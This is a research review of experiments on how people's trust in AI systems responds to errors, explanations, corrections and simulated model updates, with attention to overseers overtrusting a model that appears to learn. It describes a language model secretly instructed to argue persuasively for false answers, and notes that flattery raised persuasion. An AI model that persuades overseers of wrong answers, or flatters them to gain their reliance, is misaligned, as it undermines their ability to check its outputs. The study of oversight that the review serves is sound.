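An explanation bears on one decision, whereas an accepted correction would have to affect how people treat later outputs. Research on first impressions is closer to the second case. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people check from cooking videos whether a kitchen's staff were following a set of rules. Participants searched the videos with an AI tool that recognised actions, objects and places, such as someone washing a carrot in a sink. The tool was a real model with real weaknesses. Everyone worked through the same rules, but some participants began with rules that the tool handled well and others with rules that it handled badly. Some participants in each group also saw explanations.

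People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, because they relied too much on its answers. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves but underestimated the tool's abilities. The group that made more errors had the more accurate picture of what the tool could do, so knowing what a system is good at evidently doesn't make people check the particular output that is wrong.

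The timing of an error also matters. Nourani and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance, while later errors did so only temporarily. If that holds for corrections, an overseer who corrects a model after weeks of good work may soon rely on it as much as before, whether or not it apologises. Nourani and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of their own, in which seeing errors early left people who knew the subject with significantly lower trust, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw. An apology might therefore do little to restore the trust of an expert who finds mistakes early.

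### Language models that are consistently wrong

Unlike a mammogram suggestion, a chatbot can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on a chatbot changes with its track record. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In the first three experiments, they answered about half of the questions correctly.

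They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model secretly instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its answer.

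In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students were not told the answer. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get this feedback or not, and some of them saw only a hint stating an answer. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always argued for a false answer. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online talked to an advisor, either GPT-5 or another participant, and all got feedback.

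The table gives the share of participants who switched to the language model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

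With feedback, people relied less on a model that had misled them, though 61% of those in the first experiment still followed it after four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how much people relied on it. The difference between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could be due to chance. Of the four experiments, the third provides the best evidence on this point, because it assigned feedback at random and asked people to give up answers they were sure of.

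Reliance was also high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the language model in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. After four conversations in which the model had been right, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. That may be slightly too strong, because most of the arguments in those first conversations were for true answers, which inflates the 83%. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. This rise was significant, but only marginally so against a different baseline.

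Students' ratings of a model reflected its quality more than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, they judged that the always-wrong model had made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. In the first experiment, even with feedback, most students took the unhelpful model's advice, though they rated its reliability only 2.5 out of seven. Patton and Wickens's review also found that ratings were more sensitive than use.

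These rates come from a demanding situation and may differ in ordinary ones. The model was trying to persuade, nobody earned anything for being right, and the five conversations took place in one sitting. Real overseers have more at stake and see a model for months. They also often lack the kind of feedback that made the difference here.

### From overreliance to corrections

Some of these results support the worry that seeing a model accept corrections makes people overtrust it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, highlighting a few words made people accept more wrong answers. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants, while bare hints persuaded 17%, so fluent text is much more persuasive than a bare answer. Participants also had about 2.5 times the odds of being persuaded when the model flattered them in its first message. This is a correlation,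 but it is suggestive because a model accepting a correction often praises the user for spotting the mistake.

But an explanation defends an output, while an acceptance admits that one was wrong, and noticing errors generally made people in these experiments rely on the system less. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study are a good example. There, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what happened on the other two tasks. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were ones that most people could see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these clear mistakes to rely on the AI less, and participants on this task were the likeliest to report ignoring it. (The tasks differed in other ways too, so this remains a guess.)

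Accepting a correction may even lower trust more than refusing it would. Without feedback, people in Jones and colleagues' second and third experiments often resisted false claims about things they were sure of, but still relied on the model just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but needed someone else to confirm that the model was unreliable. A model that says "You're right, I made a mistake" partly confirms this, while one that refuses the correction leaves the user unsure who was wrong.

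The models in these experiments sometimes conceded despite their instructions. They did so in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. A concession was therefore very strong evidence that the user was right, unlike the concessions of the sycophantic models described earlier. It is hard to tell whether people relied on the model more after a concession, because there were only about 119 of them. They also became more common as a session went on, from 0.8% of first conversations to 9.0% of fifth ones, so many had no later conversation in which to measure reliance.

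High initial reliance also makes an increase harder to detect. If 83% of people already follow a model, seeing it accept a correction can raise that share by at most 17 percentage points. Even if trust never exceeds its initial level, the acceptance could do harm by undoing a justified drop in trust. Suppose an overseer expects a model to be right 90% of the time, finds several errors and lowers the estimate to 70%. The model accepts the corrections, and the overseer raises the estimate to 85%. If the model's actual accuracy was 75% throughout, the acceptance has turned 5 points of undertrust into 10 points of overtrust.

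An experimenter who asked for this overseer's estimate only at the beginning and the end would record a fall of 5 points and might conclude that correcting a model makes people more cautious. To detect the rise of 15 points, the experimenter would also have to ask after the errors and before the acceptance. Honeycutt and colleagues collected estimates after every round, which comes closer to this than a single before-and-after comparison.

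## Experiments where the model only appears to learn

In some studies, people preferred AI systems they could correct. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that the corrections may also have made those systems work better, which could explain the preference by itself. Real retraining also gives each participant a different model, and the people who correct most carefully probably get the best one.

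A simulated update avoids both problems because researchers fix the outputs in advance and can show the same ones to every group. They can also create the case that should worry an overseer most, in which a model accepts corrections but doesn't improve. However, the method requires deception, and researchers learn little about how seeing a model accept corrections affects trust from participants who see through it.

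### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, used this method with 153 people and a simulated face detector. The detector was supposed to draw a box around every face, but it missed some faces and boxed things that weren't faces. Each participant reviewed three rounds of 30 images and saw 18 mistakes in total. The researchers varied how the mistakes were spread across the rounds, so that accuracy rose for some participants, stayed constant for others and fell for the rest.

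Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong, believing their answers would go to researchers for quality control. The others also fixed mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections before the next round.

The people who fixed mistakes gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy and trusted it less, whether its accuracy rose, stayed constant or fell. The direction of the change made no significant difference. So people who corrected a model and believed it was learning thought less of it, which is the opposite of overtrust.

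Honeycutt and colleagues explain this by error salience: fixing mistakes makes them memorable. Someone who deletes one box and draws another spends longer on that image than on one the detector got right, so mistakes come to mind more easily when it is time to estimate accuracy. Suppose that each mistake counts *w* times as much in a person's memory as a right output. If the actual accuracy is *a*, the person's estimate will be

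*p* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *w*(1 − *a*))

For a detector that is right 80% of the time, a *w* of 1.5 gives an estimate of 73%, and a *w* of 2 gives 67%. (These weights are invented.)

If accuracy and *w* both stay the same, the overseer's estimate will be too low by the same amount before and after an update. The overseer undertrusts the model throughout, but the excess perceived improvement is zero. An experiment can therefore show that correctors trust a model less without showing how they judge a revision.

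The 2020 results also fit other explanations, because only the people who fixed mistakes believed the system was learning. That belief may have raised their trust, in which case fixing mistakes lowered it by more than the results suggest. Or it may have lowered their trust, because they expected an improvement and didn't see one. Research on human teams, which Honeycutt and colleagues cite, found that people trust a decision-maker less if they give their views and are ignored. Someone who has just redrawn a round of boxes and sees the detector miss more faces could feel ignored in the same way. But trust was also lower among people whose detector became more accurate, which is some evidence against this explanation, unless they didn't notice the change.

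### Separating the correction from the update

The 107-person experiment in the 2026 follow-up added the two missing groups: people who fixed mistakes but thought their work was for quality control, and people who only marked images but thought the detector was learning from their marks. Everyone who expected updates also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds, while they saw a message saying the system was updating its parameters.

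Believing in the updates had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy, trust or how much people thought the system had changed. If seeing a model accept feedback strongly inflated people's confidence, this experiment should have detected it.

With about 53 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a weaker effect. The deception also may not have fully worked. Participants who expected updates rated their agreement with "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of seven on average, with a standard deviation of 1.56. Honeycutt and colleagues take this as confirmation that participants believed them on average, but an average so close to the midpoint means that many were neutral or doubtful. Someone could also have given a low rating because they thought the system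 was using their feedback, but badly.

A stronger claim about a system can change what people expect of it. In the second experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles with a sham system that supposedly adapted to them. The description raised their expectations. These fell only slightly after people used the system, even though they made just as many errors as before. Perhaps a puzzle solver can't easily tell whether an adaptation is helping, whereas the people checking the face detector judged every output themselves. But the placebo study concluded that being able to check the system made no difference to people's expectations, so this may not be the reason.

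In the follow-up, the data for people who fixed mistakes and expected updates, and for those who did neither, came from 2020. The other two groups were new. This reuse is less of a problem than it could have been, because each main comparison has one old and one new group on each side, so a general difference between the 2020 participants and the later recruits would cancel out. Such a difference would instead appear as an interaction between fixing mistakes and expecting updates, and there was no significant interaction. However, the follow-up is only partly a new test of whether fixing mistakes lowers trust, since half of its groups had already contributed to the original finding.

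The results on that question don't match the paper's abstract, where Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 experiment. In the new analysis, fixing mistakes had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. It affected only perceived change. People who fixed mistakes perceived a larger decline in the system than people who only marked them.

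The evidence for this one significant effect is hardly stronger than the evidence for an effect on perceived accuracy. The test statistic was 3.95 for perceived change and 3.71 for perceived accuracy, and with this many people it has to reach about 3.93 to be significant at the 5% level. Fixing errors probably has a modest negative effect on both, not just on perceived change, and the experiment was too small to establish it. The evidence on trust is weaker still, so the claim that correcting a model lowers trust in it depends mostly on the 2020 experiment.

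In the follow-up, participants as a whole also rated the detector as less accurate in the third round than in the first, though it made six mistakes in every round. This change was unrelated to their group. People's estimates of accuracy can evidently drift as they use a system, and in the same paper's other two experiments they drifted upwards.

### Improvement that everyone perceived

For these experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the face detector with a program that classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks. It showed the five words that counted most towards each answer. The program was a real classifier, but the researchers deliberately gave it flaws. They trained it only on the first 70% of each book, so its training left out words that appeared only in later chapters, and they made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs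 of history. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the program classified 80% of them correctly in every round.

There were three groups in each experiment:

| Group | What people did | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Reviewed the answers and rated the relevance of the words | Researchers would look at their responses later |
| Decision-based feedback | Corrected the answers and rated the relevance of the words | The program updated between rounds |
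| Explanation-based feedback | Did the same and also chose and ranked better words | The program updated between rounds |

In the first of these experiments, 144 crowdworkers' estimates of the program's accuracy rose after every round. They all saw the same passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made the program look better. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 94 students and rotated the order of the three sets of passages. Estimates were again higher after the third round than after the first, but the round explained only about 4.5% of the variation, compared with 17% among the crowdworkers. The order of the passages may therefore have caused part of the original rise, although the participants were also different.

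In both experiments, people's estimates of the program's accuracy rose although its actual accuracy didn't change, so the whole rise counts as excess perceived improvement. But correcting the program can't be the cause, because estimates also rose among people who gave it no feedback and had no reason to think it was changing. The rise didn't differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

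People who edited the explanations corrected a program, heard that it had updated and rated it more highly each time, even though it never improved. Without the no-feedback group, this rise could easily have been mistaken for overtrust caused by seeing the model accept corrections. An experimenter has to subtract the rise that occurs without any correction or update, and doing so here left no detectable effect.

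Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to accept the program's way of reasoning. The students' ratings of the words it highlighted support this a little, since they also rose in all groups between the first round and the third. If this is right, overseers may come to think better of a system just by reading its explanations for long enough, whether or not anyone has revised it.

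### Objective and subjective feedback

Correcting mistakes seems to have made people think worse of the face detector, but neither form of feedback had that effect on the text program. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. Whether a box contains a face is objective, so correcting the detector means fixing a faulty product. Choosing the five most relevant words in a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel that they are teaching the program to think as they do. This would fit with other research in which people liked being able to adjust a system, including Dietvorst and colleagues' work on people's willingness to use imperfect algorithms they can modify.

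The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity within a task, and the two tasks differed in many other ways. Unlike the face detector, the text program gave reasons. A round of the face task contained six obvious mistakes, while a round of the text task contained three mistaken labels on passages that took more effort to read.

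The decision-based group's results also fit this account poorly. People in this group corrected the subject labels on passages, and whether a passage comes from a history book is as objective as whether a box contains a face. If correcting objective mistakes were enough to lower trust, this group should have trusted the program less than the no-feedback group did, but there was no significant difference. Error salience explains this more easily. With only two possible subjects, correcting a label takes little more work than noticing that it is wrong, whereas redrawing a box requires spending time on the mistake.

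The same comparison also tests whether believing in updates matters. The decision-based and no-feedback groups did much the same work and differed mainly in what the researchers had told them about it. They gave similar estimates and trust ratings in both experiments. So none of the follow-up's three experiments showed any sign that an update notice alone raises confidence, though all three were fairly small.

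An overseer's corrections to a language model can be objective, such as replacing a wrong date in a report, or a matter of preference, such as asking for a more cautious tone. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, preference corrections are less likely to lower the overseer's trust in the model. They are also harder to check afterwards, because there may be no agreed right answer to compare the revised output with.

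### A better or worse model before the update

Overseers often know a model's record before someone updates it. Pesenti and colleagues studied whether that record affects how people treat the updated version, measuring both what people did and what they said. In their second experiment, 354 participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box placed by a fictitious model. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

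In a first session of 40 images, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants noticed, and their agreement with the model varied accordingly. After a five-second pause in which the model was supposedly learning from all users' feedback, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the model was right on 60% of them. The model therefore appeared to improve for the 40% group, stay the same for the 60% group and get worse for the 80% group.

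The researchers measured agreement as the overlap between the model's box and the participant's final box, and accuracy as the overlap between the participant's box and the face. An overlap of 1 is complete. The table shows the results for the second session:

| Model's accuracy before → after | Agreement with the model | Trust and perceived accuracy (out of 7) | Participants' accuracy when the model was right | Participants' accuracy when it was wrong |
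|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 60% | 0.63 | 3.38 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 60% → 60% | 0.62 | 3.43 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 80% → 60% | 0.61 | 3.34 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

By the end, all the groups agreed with the model to almost the same degree and gave it almost the same ratings, whatever they had seen before the update. Given the size of the groups and how much the ratings varied, a difference of more than about 0.4 points between any two groups is unlikely.

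One small sign of overtrust was that people who had seen the model improve were slightly less accurate on the images it got wrong. The gap between their accuracy on its right and wrong boxes was 0.16, compared with 0.15 in the group that saw no change and 0.13 in the group that saw a decline, and both differences were significant. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the model more after seeing it improve, but they warn that the result could be noise. Even if the effect is real, it amounts to leaving a misplaced box one or two hundredths of its area further from the right place. These people had also seen an actual improvement, from 40% to 60%, so some additional reliance was reasonable.

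The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed, which would be reassuring. They may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group that began the second session without hearing of an update. The nearest comparison is their first experiment, in which 359 people did a single session with no update while the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, stayed at 60% or fell from 80% to 40%. People who saw most of the mistakes early agreed with the model somewhat less when it was wrong about a difficult image (0.19, compared with 0.24 in each of the other groups). The second experiment found no such difference after the update, which is what one would expect if people had reset their expectations. But ratings of the model didn't depend on the order of the mistakes in either experiment, so an update isn't needed to explain why the ratings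 were so similar in the second.

People may also have carried expectations over, but only briefly. They filled in the final questionnaire after another 40 images, enough to notice that a model is right on 60% of them. If the update notice had made people careless for the first five images, the averages for the whole session would barely show it. These participants also had to look at every image, whereas an overseer who trusts a revised model too much at first may stop checking and never see the later evidence.

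Everyone in both experiments corrected the model, so Pesenti and colleagues can't tell how correcting it affected trust. Attributing the update to all users' feedback may also have made participants less likely to feel that the model had accepted their own corrections.

A larger, older experiment gives reason to doubt that people always start afresh after an update. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020) had 605 people "train" a classifier by confirming or changing its labels on 25 pictures of dogs. A progress bar then ran for about ten seconds while the classifier supposedly updated. Participants then judged its labels on 25 more pictures, but their feedback had no effect on those labels.

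The experiment varied which pictures people trained the simulated classifier on. One group saw only pictures on which its confidence was low, and another saw only pictures on which its confidence was high. The classifier was right less often when its confidence was low, so the first group had more mistakes to correct. After the update, everyone saw a similar mixture of pictures. The first group changed 22% of the labels and rated their trust at 3.98 out of seven, while the second group changed 11% and rated their trust at 4.87.

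These participants did carry their first impressions through an update. After the update, the classifier's labels became more accurate for people who had trained it on low-confidence pictures and less accurate for people who had trained it on high-confidence ones, yet the people who had seen it get worse trusted it more. They probably trusted it too much. Going by the averages that Iuzzolino and colleagues report, roughly a fifth of the later labels would have been wrong, and these people changed only 11% of them, so they can't have caught much more than half of the mistakes.

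It is unclear why these participants kept their first impressions when the people checking blurred faces apparently didn't. Possibly, because the dog pictures were very coarse and the two breeds in each set looked alike, people often couldn't tell whether a label was right and relied on their general opinion of the classifier. Everyone corrected the classifier and saw the progress bar, so the experiment can't show how either affected trust. But it suggests that the cases a person happens to correct can matter more than the announcement that follows.

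### How far the results apply to expert overseers

The participants were mostly crowdworkers and students, who spent about five to 25 minutes on a task with little at stake. Their lack of expertise is not a strong reason to dismiss the results, because expertise matters here mainly for recognising a model's mistakes, and almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a face. Honeycutt and colleagues also excluded participants who misjudged too many of the system's right or wrong outputs. In this respect, those who remained were more like a radiologist checking obvious fractures than a novice checking subtle ones.

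Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, show how much this ability matters. They asked 56 novices and 55 people with at least a year of university entomology to review a system's labels on 40 pictures of insects and similar animals. The labels were right 47.5% of the time. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both cases, and their trust didn't change significantly during the review.

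People who knew entomology reacted to the labels they saw, but not always when the labels improved. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it when they saw mistakes. Most of those who saw the wrong labels first never came to trust the system, even though every label in the later part of the session was right. One wrote that the system "got much better towards the end" but had already lost confidence in it. Nobody in this experiment corrected the system or heard of an update, so it doesn't show whether either would have led these people to trust the system.

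The error rate in these experiments limits their comparison with expert oversight more than the choice of participants does. When a detector gets six of every 30 images wrong, people soon notice that it hasn't learned as claimed. But if a model is wrong 2% of the time and an update changes nothing, an overseer who reviews 30 outputs after the update has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes, and could easily take that as proof that the correction worked. When mistakes are rare or hard to recognise, overseers can't use experience to correct an inflated estimate of the model's accuracy, so an apology or an update notice can influence that estimate more. None of these experiments tested that situation.

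In these experiments, the response to a correction was also very plain. The detector's progress message contained no apology, thanks, restatement of the correction or immediate better answer, all of which are common in chatbot replies.

A simulated update also cannot show whether people notice a revision that makes a model worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with updates that actually changed a simulated agent. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who had seen the old and new versions only on the case they had corrected chose the better version 42% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who had seen them on a case that showed how they differed.

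In all the experiments with simulated updates, people judged the updated system after seeing its new outputs. An overseer usually has to decide how closely to check a revised model before seeing what it does. People's expectations at that point, which Smith-Renner and colleagues asked about directly, could be much higher than their estimates 30 images later.

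## Experiments comparing expected with actual improvement

To find out whether people expect too much of a correction, researchers have to ask them how much improvement they expect before showing them any new outputs, then revise the model with their feedback and measure its accuracy again. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that did this.

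### Sorting emails about hockey and baseball

The researchers asked crowdworkers to imagine sorting their boss's inbox and to judge whether a model would be worth using for the job. Each person reviewed 20 emails that the model had labelled as being about hockey or baseball. Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the three words that had most influenced each label. The researchers also assigned each person to one of three feedback groups. One group gave no feedback, another confirmed or corrected each label, and the third named the three words they thought most useful for classifying each email and the sport those words pointed to.

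The model stayed the same during the review. People who gave feedback were told that it would learn from their feedback after the 20th email. Everyone then rated the model and predicted how it would label four more emails, including one it had mislabelled during the review. They never saw an updated model's outputs, so their answers reflect only what they expected an update to do.

Smith-Renner and colleagues ran the experiment once with a weak model, which got five of the 20 emails wrong, and once with a strong model, which got two wrong. They analysed answers from 178 people for the weak model and 180 for the strong one. Participants had little trouble spotting the mistakes, since they gave a wrong answer only 1% of the time when asked which sport each email was about.

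Afterwards, the researchers put each person's feedback to use. They added the 20 labelled emails to the training data or, for people who had suggested words, raised the weight of each word by 20% for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. They then scored the updated models on test emails:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the original training data | 16 | 200 |
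| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy after label feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy after word feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Average expected change (out of 7, where 4 is no change) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Of the people who suggested words to the weak model, 76% expected it to do better on another set of emails, and the suggestions raised its accuracy by 9.7 points on average. Of those who corrected labels, 59% expected it to do better, and the corrections raised its accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Those who expected improvement were right, and the larger gain came from the type of feedback that more people expected to help.

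The people who gave no feedback were wrong more often. Nobody had told them the model would change, and it had nothing to learn from, yet 47% expected it to improve. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes on its own. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". Only 13% of this group explained that the model had nothing to learn from.

Smith-Renner and colleagues had thought explanations might cause this misunderstanding, because people who can explain their mistakes usually learn from them. But explanations had no significant effect on expected improvement in either experiment. Participants probably expected improvement because of what they already believed about machine learning.

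### One mistaken email

Participants' predictions about the email the weak model had mislabelled follow the same pattern. Among those who gave feedback, 82% expected the model to label it correctly next time, compared with 53% of those who gave none.

We can't tell whether the 82% shows overtrust, because Smith-Renner and colleagues don't report how the updated models labelled this email. For people who corrected labels, the updated model very probably got it right, because the email and its correct label had become part of a training set of only 36 emails. The effect of word feedback is harder to predict, because changing the weights of a few words by 20% may not be enough to reverse a label. If most of the updated models did label the email correctly, the 82% could have been an underestimate.

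The 53% is clearly too high. A classifier of this kind always gives the same email the same label unless someone changes the classifier, so everyone in the no-feedback group who expected a different label was mistaken. Some of them may have forgotten that the model had got this email wrong. If so, it was reasonable for them to expect the right label, because the model was right about three times in four.

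Participants also rarely expected side effects. Across the whole experiment, they predicted only four mistakes on emails that the weak model had previously got right or on emails similar to those. Research on model editing shows that retraining can break things that used to work, and an overseer who doesn't expect this has no reason to recheck them.

### When an expectation becomes overtrust

Expecting improvement is overtrust only if the expected accuracy is higher than the accuracy the model reaches. For example, a person might think the weak model is right 65% of the time and expect it to be right 80% of the time after they suggest words. That person expects too large an improvement but still underestimates the updated model, which is right 86.2% of the time.

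Smith-Renner and colleagues asked for ratings from "much worse" to "much better" rather than percentages, so the number of participants in this position is unknown. Participants also never used an updated model to sort email, so the experiments don't show whether people who expected improvement would have checked less.

The strong model gives more reason for concern. The average rating for expected change was almost the same for both models, but feedback improved the strong model by only 0.7 or 1.4 points. Part of this mismatch may come from how people understood the question. Someone who thinks of improvement as making fewer mistakes would compare the errors before and after, and feedback removed 30% to 41% of the weak model's errors and 13% to 25% of the strong model's. The gap between the models is smaller by this measure than in points, but the strong model still gained less. People who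 oversee a good model are therefore probably more likely to expect too much of a correction, because they expect about as much improvement when there is less left to fix.

They would also struggle to notice their mistake, because the difference is so small. In another 20 emails, the original strong model would make 1.1 errors on average and the updated versions 0.8 to 1.0.

The experiments also leave the role of acceptance unclear. Everyone who gave feedback was told that the model would learn from it, and nobody else was. This group's higher expectations could come from being told this, from giving feedback, or from both.

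### Choosing between the old agent and the new one

In a study by Solomon and colleagues, participants watched an agent cross a grid in a simple game. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step. Participants marked the moves they would have made differently, and the system updated the agent. This happened five times. Except in one group, people then chose whether to adopt the new version or keep the old one, after the researchers had told them explicitly that an update could make the agent better or worse.

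The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed 280, leaving out those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They showed the change in four ways:

| Group | What people saw after an update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had been updated, with no choice between versions | 69 |
| Same board | Both versions on the board where the person had just corrected the agent | 62 |
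| Random board | Both versions on a board drawn from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Salient contrast | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

In the notice-only group, which had to take every update, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where people had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score over all 18 boards. It was therefore reasonable to expect feedback to help in this game, and someone with no other information would have done well to accept every update. About a third of the updates still failed to improve the average score.

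People who saw both versions on the board they had corrected were good at judging what had happened there. When an update helped on that board, they chose the better version 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% in the salient-contrast group. But when an update lowered the agent's average score, they adopted the worse agent more often than they rejected it. This is the result mentioned earlier: 42.0% of their choices were right, compared with 72.7% in the salient-contrast group. (The statistical tests count every choice separately, although each person made several. This makes the differences look more certain than they are, but a gap of 31 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.)

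Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a bias towards assuming that feedback helps. That may be part of it, but many of these people had also seen misleading evidence. Going by the notice-only group, at least nine in every 100 updates helped on the corrected board without helping overall, which is about a quarter of all the updates that didn't help overall. People who adopted the new agent after watching it do better on the corrected board were following the evidence, but that evidence came from the board where the update was most likely to have worked. Measuring the bias by itself would have required a group that chose between the versions without seeing either.

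The same-board group was also the most satisfied with how the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback, rating it 5.06 out of seven, compared with 4.55 in the salient-contrast group and 4.47 in the random-board group. A chatbot that immediately fixes the answer a user complained about gives much the same kind of demonstration. The fix shows very clearly that the correction had an effect, but it is poor evidence about everything else.

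People who test a model themselves may not judge it much better. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 crowdworkers train an image recogniser with a few snapshots, test it and retrain it. Participants varied the size, angle, location and lighting of the objects in their training pictures, but their tests included little variation and few unusual cases. Most participants kept the same strategy when they retrained the recogniser.

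Salient contrast worked better in the game, but it would be hard to use elsewhere. To find the board where two versions differ most, the system has to score both on many boards. A developer who can do that could report each version's average score instead. The method would be more useful where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a rule for scoring it. The system would then need another way to find revealing examples.

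The updates also differed from ordinary retraining. Solomon and colleagues had trained six policies (sets of rules for choosing moves) in advance, for example some with a heavy penalty for lava and some with a light one. After each round, the system looked among policies similar to the current one and picked whichever agreed best with all the person's corrections so far. Swapping in a different policy can change behaviour that nobody had corrected, possibly more than a few new training examples would. The share of harmful updates is therefore a poor guide to how often real corrections do harm. But the difficulty of judging a broad change from the case that prompted it should carry over to ordinary retraining.

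### Letting the agent play for money

After the fifth round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, and their bonus depended on the score. This choice measures reliance, which most of the experiments described so far did not measure.

People in the salient-contrast group delegated to the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group but only marginal compared with the other two, even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. More encouragingly for calibration, people in the salient-contrast group who delegated had better agents than those who played themselves. Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups, so the decision to delegate there had little to do with how good the agent was.

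The agents in the salient-contrast group had the highest average scores, at 9.77 compared with 8.11 in the notice-only group, partly because people there had rejected more of the bad updates. Some additional reliance on these agents was therefore reasonable, so delegating more often isn't necessarily overtrust.

Participants didn't come away with an inflated opinion of the agent either. After five rounds of corrections and updates, they still rated its skill below their own, averaging 3.64 in the salient-contrast group, 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the notice-only group on a scale where four means equal. The researchers had deliberately made the agent's mistakes easy to see, so overseers of a more capable system might be less sure of themselves. The study also measured delegation only at the end, so it can't show whether people relied on the agent too much just after a particular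 update.

### Watching a model learn

Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out that when people teach a model, their expectations shape the feedback they give, which makes it hard to study how they judge the model's progress. They add that researchers have paid little attention to this question. One way around the problem is to have people watch someone else teach the model.

Teso and Kersting (2019) did this with 17 undergraduates in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the published version of their earlier paper. The students read about a program that was learning to classify tiny black-and-white images, which counted as positive if both top corners were white. Each session had five rounds, in which the program labelled an image and an annotator supplied the right label. The program was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

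The students saw this session three times with the same images and labels. The first time, there were no explanations. The second time, each label came with the two pixels that mattered most to it, and from the fourth round onwards these were the two top corners. The third time, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes to each question:

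| | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

When the program gave no explanations, two right answers in a row persuaded 11 students that it had learned to classify correctly. This was rather weak evidence, since a program that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time, and most of the students sensibly wanted to see more. When the program gave the same two right answers but its explanations never reached the right rule, only five students believed it had learned. So an apparent improvement can persuade fewer people when they see a reason to doubt it.

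This is a very small study, and students who saw the same images three times could easily guess what it was about. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), a team that included Teso and Kersting, called it "ad-hoc" in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* and replaced it with a redesigned study. They too conclude that interacting with a model's explanations encourages or discourages trust as appropriate. In the original study, the researchers wrote the sessions for a questionnaire, so there is no measured accuracy to compare with what the students believed. The students also watched without correcting anything, so their answers can't show what correcting would have added.

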